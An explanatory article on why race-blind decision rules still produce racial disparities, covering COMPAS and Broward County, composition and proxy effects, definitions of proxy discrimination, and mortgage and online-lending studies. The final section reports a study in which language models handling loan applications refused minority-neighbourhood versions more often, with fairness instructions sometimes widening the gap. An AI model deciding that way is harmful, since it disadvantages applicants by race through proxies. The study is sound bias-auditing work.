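# Fairness through blindness and conditional statistical parity: why a decision rule that ignores race still produces racial disparities

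## What do blindness and conditional statistical parity ask of a decision rule?

Fairness through blindness is the principle that a decision about a person should not depend on race, sex or any other legally protected characteristic, and that the way to ensure this is to leave the characteristic out of the information used to decide. It applies to any rule for sorting people, such as a bank's rule for borrowers or a court's rule for defendants. Conditional statistical parity instead tests the decisions such a rule produces. It compares how often each racial group receives a given decision among people who are alike in a few respects that count as good reasons for treating people differently, such as the length of a criminal record. Rules that leave out race usually still produce different results by race, although many people expect them to pass any reasonable test of racial fairness. Much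 of the argument is over which of those differences matter.

### The pretrial case

After an arrest, an American judge has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on a prediction of whether the defendant would commit a violent crime if released. Judges across the country now use software to help make that prediction.

X is what the judge or the software sees about the defendant, such as age and criminal record, and A is the protected attribute, race. The outcome Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime after release and 0 if not. The decision D is 1 for detention and 0 for release. The judge does not know Y when deciding, and nobody ever learns it for a defendant who stays in jail. A decision rule, d, turns X and possibly A into a decision. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and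 colleagues, 2017) uses much the same setup.

The forecast takes the form of a risk score, an estimate of the probability of the outcome given a person's features:

s(x) ≈ Pr(Y = 1 | X = x)

The bar means "given", or "among people with". A score that used race would also have A to the right of the bar.

A threshold rule takes the action whenever the risk score exceeds a cut-off, t:

D = 1 if s(x) > t, otherwise D = 0

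*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the cut-off for detention by weighing costs against benefits. Detaining somebody has a cost, c, to the defendant and to public funds, and this cost is certain. The benefit, b, is the crime prevented, which comes only with probability s(x). Detention is therefore worthwhile when s(x) × b is greater than c, that is, when the risk s(x) is above c/b. If b is twice c, the cut-off is 50 per cent. The cut-off does not depend on race as long as c is the same for every defendant. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that c might differ, since detaining a Black defendant could, hypothetically, do more social harm.

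Calibration is a property of the score, not the decision. It means that people with the same score, S, have the outcome equally often in every group.

Pr(Y = 1 | S, A) = Pr(Y = 1 | S)

If 60 per cent of white defendants with a score of seven reoffend, then about 60 per cent of Black defendants with a seven should too. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, a score that ranked everybody backwards would also meet this requirement.

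Statistical parity, which some authors call demographic parity, means that each group receives the decision at the same rate:

E[D | A] = E[D]

E stands for the average, and the average of zeros and ones is the share of ones, which here is the share of defendants in jail.

Blindness is the requirement that a rule give the same decision to people who differ only in the protected attribute:

d(x, a) = d(x, a′) for every x and any two groups a and a′

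One can check whether a rule is blind to race by running the same file through it twice with only the race changed, without counting how many people of each race end up in jail. Legal scholars tend to call blindness "anti-classification", and some computer scientists call it "fairness through unawareness".

Conditional statistical parity means that among people with the same legitimate factors, L, each group receives the decision at the same rate:

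E[D | L, A] = E[D | L]

L is a short list of features, drawn from X, that one accepts as justifying differences in treatment. People who share the same values of L make up a stratum. In their tests, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used only the number of prior convictions, sorted into four bins: none, one or two, three or four, and five or more. The equation has to hold in each of these four strata. If the rule detains a third of the white defendants with three or four convictions, it has to detain a third of the Black defendants with three or four convictions. It may detain a much smaller share of people with clean records, so the overall detention rates can still differ if a larger share of one group has long records.

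How strict conditional statistical parity is depends on which factors are in L. If L is empty, everyone falls into one stratum and the requirement reduces to statistical parity. If L contains all of X, the requirement becomes blindness, because people with identical files must then be treated the same whatever their race. If L contains only some of the factors the rule uses, a blind rule can easily violate the requirement. Suppose Black and white defendants in the stratum with two prior convictions differ in age, and the rule counts youth as a risk. The rule will then detain one group more often than the other within that stratum, even though it doesn't use race.

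### Broward County

Much of the argument about these definitions relies on records from Broward County, Florida. Most defendants booked into the jail there answer a questionnaire for COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program developed by the for-profit company Northpointe. COMPAS uses 137 questions, including whether a parent ever went to prison and how often the defendant got into fights at school. Defendants answer some, and staff fill in others from criminal records. The news organisation ProPublica reported that race is not one of the questions. Each defendant gets separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, of violent reoffending and of failing to appear in court. A score of 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

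COMPAS is therefore a blind score, but the decisions in Broward were not necessarily blind, because the judge who reads the score also sees the defendant.

The dispute became public in May 2016 with *Machine Bias*, by Angwin, Larson and colleagues. Among Broward defendants who did not reoffend in the next two years, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants had a medium-risk or high-risk label, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7 per cent of white defendants had a low-risk label, compared with 28.0 per cent of Black defendants. These disparities arose even though the questionnaire behind the labels never asked about race.

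*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by Larson, Mattu and colleagues, describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters got the scores of all 18,610 people assessed by Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They matched these people to the county's criminal records by name and date of birth, and found a matching error rate of 3.75 per cent in a check of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor matters. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, which weakens every Broward figure.

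The reporters also ran a regression that held prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending equal. Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a score above low. This is close to a test of conditional statistical parity, but it differs by including later reoffending, which no judge can see at the time of the decision and so could not be on a list of legitimate factors.

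According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, Northpointe rejected the analysis, arguing that false alarm rates were the wrong measure and that the right one was how often the score's predictions came true in each group. On that measure COMPAS did treat the races alike. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found much the same rates of new arrest among defendants with a score of seven, at 60 per cent for white defendants and 61 per cent for Black defendants. Both sides calculated correctly, but the reporters grouped people by what they later did, while the company grouped them by score. Alexandra Chouldechova has since proved that no score can equalise both sets of figures when the groups reoffend at different rates.

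Corbett-Davies and colleagues ran their own tests on a smaller set from the same records, covering 3,377 defendants, 1,918 of them Black and 1,459 white. It lists each defendant's race, age, sex, number of prior convictions and COMPAS score for violent crime. They kept only people whom police had arrested for a violent crime within two years and people who had spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest, so every defendant has a known outcome. They then built their own risk score from every recorded feature except race. Given one defendant who reoffended violently and one who did not, their score ranked the first as riskier 75 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve its accuracy, which makes this a very favourable case for blindness. Yet a single cut-off on the score would detain 40 per cent of the Black defendants and 18 per cent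 of the white defendants.

### Where the terms come from

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, criticizes "fairness through blindness". An appendix called "Catalog of Evils" describes this as simply ignoring attributes such as sex or race, and explains how to get around it by using other data about a person that can carry the same information. A feature that can stand in for the protected attribute is called a proxy.

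Dwork and her co-authors also distrusted statistical parity, because a firm can satisfy it by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a minority and later cite their failure as a reason not to select from the group. They proposed instead that a rule should treat similar individuals similarly, using a public measure of how similar any two people are for a given task. The rule's fairness then depends on the measure, and they admit that finding one is among the hardest parts of the scheme. One can treat a list of legitimate factors as a crude substitute for the measure. If the only factor is prior convictions, for example, two defendants are similar if they have the same number.

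Conditional parity grew out of a complaint about overcorrection. In their 2011 conference paper *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders objected that existing methods for removing discrimination from software treated every difference between groups as discrimination. They pointed to a standard dataset in which men worked 42.4 hours a week on average and women 36.4, with average incomes of $30,400 and $10,900. A program that equalised the incomes would pay a man less than a woman for the same hours. They claimed only that working hours explain part of the income gap, and six hours a week could hardly explain all of a nearly threefold difference. They called a feature like working hours an "explanatory attribute" and left the choice of such features to the law or to experts in the field.

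The same three researchers developed the idea in a 2013 journal article, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, using hiring as the example. If many of the male candidates but few of the female candidates are highly educated, an employer who selects on education will accept more men, and the researchers regard that difference as tolerable. They called the requirement "conditional non-discrimination".

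The terms "conditional statistical parity" and "legitimate" factors come from the 2017 paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who drew on this earlier work. They proposed conditional parity as a repair to blindness. They noted that hardly any legitimate feature is wholly uncorrelated with race, so no rule is ever completely blind, and that blindness need not reduce disparities. In a footnote, they wrote that conditional parity "mitigates these limitations of the blindness approach while preserving its intuitive appeal". The body of the paper is mostly about how much this requirement, and others like it, would reduce public safety.

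### Two ideas from US law

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, for instance by detaining Black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants. The Constitution's equal protection guarantee forbids government officials from acting with a "discriminatory purpose", and courts treat any official rule that sorts people by race as suspect.

A practice that is neutral on its face has a disparate impact when it disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification, whatever the intent behind it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance.

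Blindness fits the first idea, since a rule that never receives race cannot openly sort by it. Conditional statistical parity is closer to the second, with the list of legitimate factors serving as the justification. Neither match is exact. Officials can choose a neutral-looking requirement for a racial purpose, as they did with the literacy tests that kept Black Americans from voting until the 1960s. Such a rule is still blind by the definition above.

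Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, told Angwin and colleagues that it is difficult to build a risk score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out makes the score less accurate. If he is right, removing race from the questionnaire would do little to prevent racial disparities. Why does a rule that ignores race still produce them? And does comparing only people with the same legitimate factors isolate the unfair part of a disparity, or only change which differences one looks at?

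## Why does a rule that never sees race still produce different outcomes by race?

A rule that does not use race can still detain one group more often than another, for three separate reasons. The groups may differ in the features the rule does use, such as prior convictions (composition). If race helps predict the outcome, removing it shifts part of its weight onto features that correlate with it (absorption). The records may also contain errors that fall more heavily on one group. Removing race does not change differences in composition or correct the records.

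### Composition

A group's detention rate is a sum over strata. For each stratum, one multiplies the detention rate there by the share of the group that falls into it:

E[D | A = a] = Σ Pr(L = l | A = a) × E[D | L = l, A = a]

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 defendants each face a detention rule that uses only prior convictions. The rule detains 5 per cent of people with none, 20 per cent of people with one or two, and 60 per cent of people with three or more, whatever their group.

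| Prior convictions | Detention rate | Group 1 | Group 1 detained | Group 2 | Group 2 detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 600 | 30 | 300 | 15 |
| 1–2 | 20% | 300 | 60 | 400 | 80 |
| 3 or more | 60% | 100 | 60 | 300 | 180 |
| All | | 1,000 | 150 (15.0%) | 1,000 | 275 (27.5%) |

The whole 12.5-point difference is a composition gap, the part of a disparity that arises because the groups are distributed differently across the strata. The within-stratum gap, the difference between the groups' detention rates inside one stratum, is zero in every row. The rule is blind and satisfies conditional statistical parity with prior convictions as the legitimate factor, yet it detains nearly twice as many people from Group 2.

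Most of the gap comes from people with the longest records. The share of Group 2 in that stratum is 20 points higher than the share of Group 1, and at a detention rate of 60 per cent this adds 12 points to the gap. The middle stratum adds 2 points, and the stratum with clean records subtracts 1.5. The gap therefore depends both on how the groups' records differ and on how sharply the detention rate rises with the number of convictions. If the rule detained 30 per cent of the top stratum instead of 60, the two groups' detention rates would be 12.0 and 18.5 per cent, and the gap would fall by about half. These figures don't show why Group 2 has longer records, which could be because of more crime, more policing or both.

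A single risk cut-off can detain two groups at different rates even when their average risk is the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same mean risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. When they applied the same cut-off to both, it detained a larger share of the population with more high-risk people. The detention rate is the share of a group above the cut-off, and groups with the same average can differ in that share.

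### Absorption

Now suppose race does predict the outcome, even among people who are alike on the other recorded features. Race could be correlated with something nobody recorded, such as how heavily police patrol a person's neighbourhood, so this does not mean that race causes crime.

Let X be 1 if a defendant is out of work and 0 if not, with half of all defendants in each category. Let A be 1 for members of one racial group and 0 for everyone else. The true risk is:

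s = 0.10 + 0.04X + 0.10A

Being out of work adds 4 points of risk, and belonging to the group adds 10. The group makes up 70 per cent of defendants who are out of work and 20 per cent of those with jobs.

Somebody now deletes A and fits the model again. The best available estimate for a person with X = 1 is the average risk of everyone with X = 1, which is 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.21. For X = 0 it is 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.12. The blind model is therefore:

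s = 0.12 + 0.09X

The weight on X has more than doubled, from 0.04 to 0.09, although the effect of being out of work has not changed. The extra 0.05 is the weight of race, 0.10, times the difference in racial make-up between the two values of X, 0.70 − 0.20. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If race added nothing to the prediction once X was known, or if the racial make-up were the same at both values of X, the weight on X would stay at 0.04.

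The effect of this on the disparity depends on the share of each group that is out of work, which is 78 per cent for the group with A = 1 and 27 per cent for everyone else, a difference of 50.5 points.

| Model | Calculation | Gap in mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.505 | 12.0 points |
| Blind | 0.09 × 0.505 | 4.5 points |
| Blind, with X at its true weight | 0.04 × 0.505 | 2.0 points |

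Ignoring race reduced the gap here from 12.0 points to 4.5. Of the remaining gap, 2.0 points reflect the difference in employment at its true weight, which is composition. The other 2.5 arise because X partly stands in for race. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, call the influence of race as an input its direct effect and its influence through correlated inputs its proxy effect. They propose a way to restore X to its true weight.

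The blind model also makes systematic errors about individuals. It gives an unemployed person outside the higher-risk group a risk of 21 per cent, when the true risk is 14 per cent, because most of the unemployed people in the data belong to that group.

A small gap in average risk can produce a large gap in decisions. With a cut-off of 15 per cent, the blind model would detain everyone who is out of work and nobody else. It would therefore detain 78 per cent of one group and 27 per cent of the other, although their average risk differs by only 4.5 percentage points. The model that uses race would produce an even wider gap, detaining everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

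### Errors in the records

Removing race (A) from a decision rule does not correct errors in the inputs (X) or the recorded outcome (Y). If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its members will have longer records and will also appear to reoffend more often. Yang and Dobbie note that using prior arrests as an input can carry past discrimination into the score. A race-blind model can therefore predict arrests very accurately and still predict crime unfairly.

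Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested the effect of such errors by adding them deliberately. In a set of chest X-rays, they relabelled some of the women who had a disease as healthy, trained a model on the altered data and tested it on correct data. With accurate labels, the rates at which the model caught disease in men and women differed by 1 point. The gap grew to 9 points when they relabelled one sick woman in five, and to 48 when they relabelled all of them. When they made the equivalent change to the labels of Black defendants in the COMPAS data, the gap between the races did not change significantly.

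The difference seems to depend on how well the other data predict group membership. A patient's sex can be predicted almost perfectly from X-ray images, so the model could reproduce an error that affected only women. Race is much harder to predict from the COMPAS features, and there the false labels lowered the model's performance for both groups.

### How much ordinary data reveals about race

Redundant encoding occurs when other features jointly carry the same information as the protected attribute, even if each one carries little of it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such visit is not enough to guess a person's sex reliably, but a whole browsing history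 contains many similar signals, which together make the guess much easier.

Many features that each differ only slightly between groups can together predict a person's group accurately. Suppose two groups are the same size and each feature differs between them by a fifth of a standard deviation. With one feature, you can guess a person's group correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the features are independent of each other, 25 of them raise this to 69 per cent, 100 to 84 per cent and 400 to 98 per cent.

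According to the textbook chapter, the protected attribute is generally redundant when a model has enough other features, and a model trained without it will be essentially the same function as one trained with it. In the unemployment example, the only other feature, X, was a rough guide to group membership, so the blind model reproduced only part of the original 12-point gap. Adding more features that correlate with race would widen the gap back towards 12 points.

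A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from a police narrative with no mention of race, names or skin colour. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) evaluates bc2, a program the researchers built to black out this information with a language model. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The researchers checked whether the program missed anything, and also asked how well one could still guess the arrested person's race if it missed nothing.

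They used 1,445 police reports from 36 states, each about a single arrestee whose race the report recorded. A language model rated each narrative on a long list of possible racial cues, including names, addresses, clothing, vehicles and manner of speaking. They then fitted a statistical model to those ratings to predict whether the arrestee was white. To test it, they paired reports from the same county, one about a white arrestee and one about a non-white arrestee, and counted how often the statistical model rated the white arrestee as more likely to be white.

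| Information left in the narrative | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.1% |
| Without race, names and skin colour, as the law requires | 70.2% |
| Also without locations, hair and eye colour | 62.7% |
| Only the county's demographics, the alleged offence and the basic structure of the report | 52.9% |

More than half of the advantage over that bare minimum remains after the redactions the law requires. The lower figures come from dropping whole categories of cues from the statistical model, so they describe perfect redaction, which no program achieves. It is also unclear how the figures apply to people, because an experienced local prosecutor may be better or worse than a language model at reading such cues, as Walia and colleagues point out.

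Résumés can also reveal an applicant's ethnocultural group after identifying details are removed. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), language models identified the group from such résumés correctly about 76 per cent of the time. Every model was always right when the remaining cues were most obvious, but accuracy with the faintest cues ranged from 9 per cent for the weakest model to 69 per cent for the strongest.

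### The Broward result

Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a race-free risk score from the Broward County records, which contain far less information than a police narrative or a résumé. Their cut-off detained 30 per cent of all defendants, the same share that COMPAS labelled medium or high risk. It still detained 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among defendants whose arrest records showed no later violent crime, it detained 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants.

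The researchers' main explanation is that a larger share of Black defendants had high risk scores, partly because they were more likely to have prior arrests, which strongly predict reoffending.

Absorption probably played a small part, since adding race did not make the model more accurate. Race would also add nothing if the other features already revealed it completely, but a model that Ceccon and colleagues trained to identify race from the other features in the COMPAS data ranked pairs of defendants correctly only 69 per cent of the time. So if race had carried much predictive weight of its own in Broward, adding it should have helped. Accuracy is a fairly blunt measure, though, and could miss a small amount of absorption.

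We cannot tell from the Broward data how much of the gap comes from errors in the records, because both the main predictor and the outcome are based on arrests or convictions. If police in the county arrested Black residents more readily, the model would show the same 40 and 18 per cent and the same accuracy.

### What counts as a proxy?

People often describe this by calling a feature such as a postcode a proxy for race. They mean different things by "proxy", and which features an auditor will object to depends on the definition. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares definitions from law, economics and computer science and breaks them into their parts.

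Under the loosest definition, a feature is a proxy if it can be used to work out the protected attribute, which Tschantz calls capacity. Capacity comes in degrees and depends on the population measured. He imagines a feature that has no correlation with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta, and asks whether a hiring program that employers use mostly in Atlanta relies on a proxy.

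Real proxies vary in this way too. Lenders rarely have a person's race on record, so they often estimate it from surname and address. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports that in North Carolina this method misclassified about 40 per cent of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65 per cent in the richest.

Capacity to stand in for race is too broad a criterion for a proxy, because almost every variable has some. Tschantz's counterexample is a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The test correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a stand-in for race in any ordinary sense.

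*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta et al., 2017) gives a stricter definition, in which a proxy is any intermediate quantity in a program that is strongly associated with the protected class and also causally influences the output. This definition covers combinations of features as well as single ones, and it still counts the sickle-cell test as a proxy.

Whether the test counts as a proxy for race depends on why it is useful. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whose definition Tschantz discusses, count a feature as a proxy when its usefulness comes at least partly from its link to the protected group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve uses a narrower definition, which requires that the feature predict the outcome only through that link.

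In the unemployment example, 0.05 of X's 0.09 weight in the blind model comes from race and 0.04 from unemployment itself. X is therefore a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition but not under the Federal Reserve's. Features like X, with some predictive value of their own and some that comes from race, are probably the usual case, so the choice between "only" and "in part" often decides whether a feature counts as a proxy.

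An auditor can look for the part of X's weight that stands in for race by fitting the model with and without race. If the weight on X falls when race is included, as it does here from 0.09 to 0.04, X was acting as a proxy. Tschantz traces this approach to a US Federal Trade Commission report and warns that it can mislead. When two features are equally informative, some common fitting methods split the weight between them or give it all to one more or less arbitrarily, so the comparison can make either feature look like a proxy for the other.

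Other authors define proxies causally. Kilbertus and colleagues, for example, require that the protected attribute affect the proxy. Tschantz objects with the case of an employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs and so prefers applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. That willingness works as a proxy for low medical costs, but good health causes both and neither causes the other.

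Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define proxies using logic instead of statistics. Under their definition, a feature is a proxy if, in some context, knowing its value lets you deduce the protected attribute. Their example comes from a well-known set of German credit records. No single woman in the records wanted a loan to buy a car, so anyone in them who is single and buying a car must be a man, although neither fact reveals much alone. This pattern could easily be an accident of a small dataset, but a model fitted to the same data could still learn it.

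A feature that has almost no overall correlation with a group can still reveal that some people belong to it, because one of the feature's values occurs almost only among members. In simulations by Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, the usual summary measures mostly missed such features, so Sharma proposes judging a feature by its most revealing value.

Tschantz does not settle on a single definition of proxy discrimination. He thinks the term is useful for naming a group of related worries, but that a rule against proxies as such would either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification.

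### Why not drop every correlated feature?

Yang and Dobbie concluded that removing the features correlated with race is unlikely to work either, because nearly all the inputs to such a model correlate with race. Every commonly used prediction tool they surveyed already excluded race, and many also excluded employment and education. The tools usually keep the current charge and the criminal record, and a tool for predicting crime would have little left without them.

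Removing features one at a time also achieves less than it appears to, because the remaining features absorb part of the weight of those removed, just as X did with race. Preventing this would require removing features until the rest, taken together, revealed nothing about race. A rule built on what was left would detain every group at the same rate, which is statistical parity, but only by discarding information about individuals, some of which there is good reason to consider relevant.

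Removing a single proxy for race can reduce a model's accuracy only slightly. Sharma trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sharma's test flagged education as a proxy because people without a high-school diploma were much more likely than others to belong to the census category "some other race". Without education, the share of pairs of people the model ranked correctly fell from 89.6 to 88.7 per cent. But the test flagged education because of one group and one end of the education scale. An auditor who checked every feature against every group this way would flag many more features, and the losses would add up.

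Lenders use judgement to decide which variables are acceptable. Sharma cites research in which institutions described keeping green, yellow and red lists of variables. Credit scores clearly differ between racial groups, but the industry has agreed to treat them as acceptable. Sharma proposes adjusting a suspect feature instead of deleting it.

In some decisions, the information that correlates with race is also evidence the decision-maker needs. Walia and colleagues left quoted speech in the police narratives, even where a victim's dialect might hint at race, because a prosecutor needs to know what people said. They also could not hide the alleged offence, which the prosecutor must decide whether to charge, or the county, where the prosecutor works.

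## How much disparity remained where race was removed in practice?

American mortgage lenders use automated underwriting systems that are not allowed to use an applicant's race or neighbourhood. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) worked out what would have happened in 2018 and 2019 if lenders had followed these systems' recommendations. The denial rate would still have been about 9 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants. The gap was about the same in lenders' actual decisions, where human underwriters had the final say.

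Whether blindness helped here depends on the comparison. The blind systems left a 9-point gap in denial rates, which is far from parity, but they made almost no difference compared with the underwriters. If the comparison is with a rule that uses race, the effect of blindness depends on which way race counted. Removing race narrowed the gap in the unemployment example, where race raised one group's estimated risk. Removing it widens the gap when a rule uses race in a group's favour, as many selective American universities did until 2023. Studies of blindness often seem to disagree because they use different baselines.

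### Who gets a mortgage

In the early 1990s, before automated underwriting became routine, Munnell and colleagues found that lenders' refusal rate was about 8 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants with similar finances. To get a comparable figure for the present, Bhutta and colleagues used confidential data, including credit scores, that lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They kept nearly 9 million applications that had gone through one of the three main automated systems.

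These systems estimate an applicant's risk of default from credit history, debts, savings and similar features, and recommend whether to approve the loan. An underwriter then checks the documents and decides. Lenders can be stricter than the systems, and they refused applicants in every group more often than the systems recommended. They refused 18 per cent of Black applicants and 8 per cent of white applicants.

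Much of the gap comes from composition. The average credit score of Black applicants was about 40 points below that of white applicants, and they also had lower incomes and larger debts relative to income. The gap shrinks as the researchers compare applicants who are more alike:

| Applicants compared | Black–white gap in denials | Hispanic–white gap in denials |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 points | 3.1 points |
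| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also similar in credit score, debts, down payment, income, lender, and county and month of application | 2 points | 1 point |

Bhutta and colleagues doubt that discrimination explains all of the remaining 2-point gap. The automated systems cannot react to race directly, yet they also turned down Black applicants 1.5 points more often than white applicants who matched on every recorded feature. Black applicants must therefore have been somewhat weaker on features that the systems used but the data lacked, such as cash reserves. Among the 100 largest lenders, the least strict also had unexplained gaps close to zero. The argument from the automated systems is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the systems treated them almost exactly like matching white applicants, but lenders still refused them 1 and 1.4 points more often,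 respectively.

The drop from 8 points to 2 since the 1990s is the best evidence that mortgage decisions have become less biased. It is weaker evidence that blind software caused the change, because Bhutta and colleagues credit lenders' better compliance with fair-lending law, and automated underwriting spread over the same period. They also found no clear sign that the remaining gap was smaller at online lenders, where applicants never meet a loan officer. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025 reports the same remaining gap of 1 to 2 points.

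*The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) found that in 2024 lenders denied Black applicants home-purchase loans 14.6 percentage points more often than white applicants. The gap was 12.3 points among applicants with the same income and loan size, and 7.8 points among similar applicants to the same lender. Garcia and Garriga attribute roughly half of the disparity to where people apply, since Black applicants more often apply to lenders with high denial rates.

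The unexplained gap of 7.8 points in 2024 doesn't mean that bias has roughly quadrupled since 2019. The public data contain no credit scores, so Garcia and Garriga could not compare applicants on the factor that differs most between the groups. Lenders gave credit history as the main reason for 37 per cent of refusals of Black applicants and 31 per cent of refusals of white applicants, which suggests that the missing scores matter. The samples also differ, because Bhutta and colleagues included refinancing. Garcia and Garriga attribute the unexplained gap to a mixture of missing information and possible unequal treatment.

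### What borrowers pay

Lenders also set prices, and a blind model can affect prices differently from approvals. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted default on American mortgages with a traditional statistical model and with machine learning. They distinguished two ways a better model could change racial gaps. It could fit the relationship between ordinary features and default more closely, which they call flexibility, or infer an excluded characteristic from the other features, which they call triangulation. Triangulation is the absorption described in the previous section.

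Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning, and the switch widened the gaps in interest rates between groups in the researchers' simulation of the credit market. Most of the effect came from the new model's flexibility, so hiding race more thoroughly would not have prevented it. Bhutta and colleagues note that the same work found slightly smaller gaps in denial rates. A lender that replaces one race-blind model with a better one could therefore lend to more minority applicants and still widen the gap in the interest rates the groups pay.

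Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared online lenders with traditional ones. They studied loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, had bought and bundled for investors, and loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves buyers with small down payments. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers who posed the same risk, and the extra interest totaled more than $450 million a year.

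Online lenders had about the same racial gaps as other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans. On FHA loans, their gaps were smaller in 2009–2015, and again for refinancing in 2018–2019. These smaller gaps cover only part of the market, and they cannot be attributed to blindness alone, because online lenders differ from banks in other ways, including their costs and the customers they attract.

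The extra cost per borrower was small in later data. Bhutta and colleagues found that in 2018–2019, Black borrowers paid interest rates an unexplained 0.01 percentage points higher than white borrowers did, and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 0.02 points higher. On a $200,000 loan, that is $1 or $2 a month.

### A lender that never saw race

The mortgage studies cannot isolate the effect of a blind model, because people make the final decisions. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 personal loans from 2019 that an American online platform's software approved and priced without human involvement. The underwriting model excluded race and gender, and the platform gave the researchers every variable the model used.

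Coots and colleagues compared the profits on loans to different racial groups. The usual audit, which looks for a racial gap among borrowers who are alike on every variable, would find nothing because a blind model gives those borrowers identical prices. If a lender prices each loan correctly for its risk, loans to every group should earn about the same. A group whose loans earn less has, on average, paid too little for its risk.

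Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent a year, compared with 7.7 per cent for Black borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1 per cent and loans to men 8.3 per cent. The platform's prices therefore favoured Black borrowers and men. Lower risk does not explain the lower returns on their loans. The platform deliberately seeks higher returns on riskier loans, and these borrowers were among the riskiest groups, with profit targets among the highest.

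The researchers traced the difference partly to the risk estimates. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained a blind model on the same variables. This model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. The blind model in the unemployment example made the same kind of mistake.

Adding race and gender to the pricing model would correct its errors but break fair-lending law. It would tend to raise prices for Black borrowers and lower them for women. Leaving race out therefore narrowed the racial gap in prices compared with a model that uses it. Women, however, paid more than their repayments justified because the model ignored gender.

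The profit figures cover only people who got a loan, so they cannot show whether the model turned away the wrong applicants. The platform also had to estimate race from names and addresses. This method misses many Black people, especially in richer areas, as the North Carolina voter records showed. The borrowers the platform counted as Black may therefore have been poorer than Black borrowers in general, which would exaggerate the difference in risk.

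### Language models that read the neighbourhood

Some lenders now use language models to help process applications, and these models react to details that an older scoring system would never receive. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 real applications that lenders in five states had refused, all for homes in areas where most residents were Black or Hispanic, or where at least 30 per cent were Asian. The researchers gave four small open models two versions of each application. One version contained the real area's minority share and relative income, and the other contained those of a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region with a similar income. The applicant's income, debts and loan were identical in both, and neither version mentioned race.

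Three of the four models refused the minority-area version clearly more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of the minority-area versions and 34.0 per cent of the white-area versions. Mistral-7B hardly reacted. The researchers also tried adding instructions. One told the model to ignore the neighbourhood and decide only on the applicant's finances, while another told it to act as a fair-lending examiner. The average gaps in denial rates, in percentage points, were:

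| Model | No added instruction | "Ignore the neighbourhood" | "Act as an examiner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

A general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

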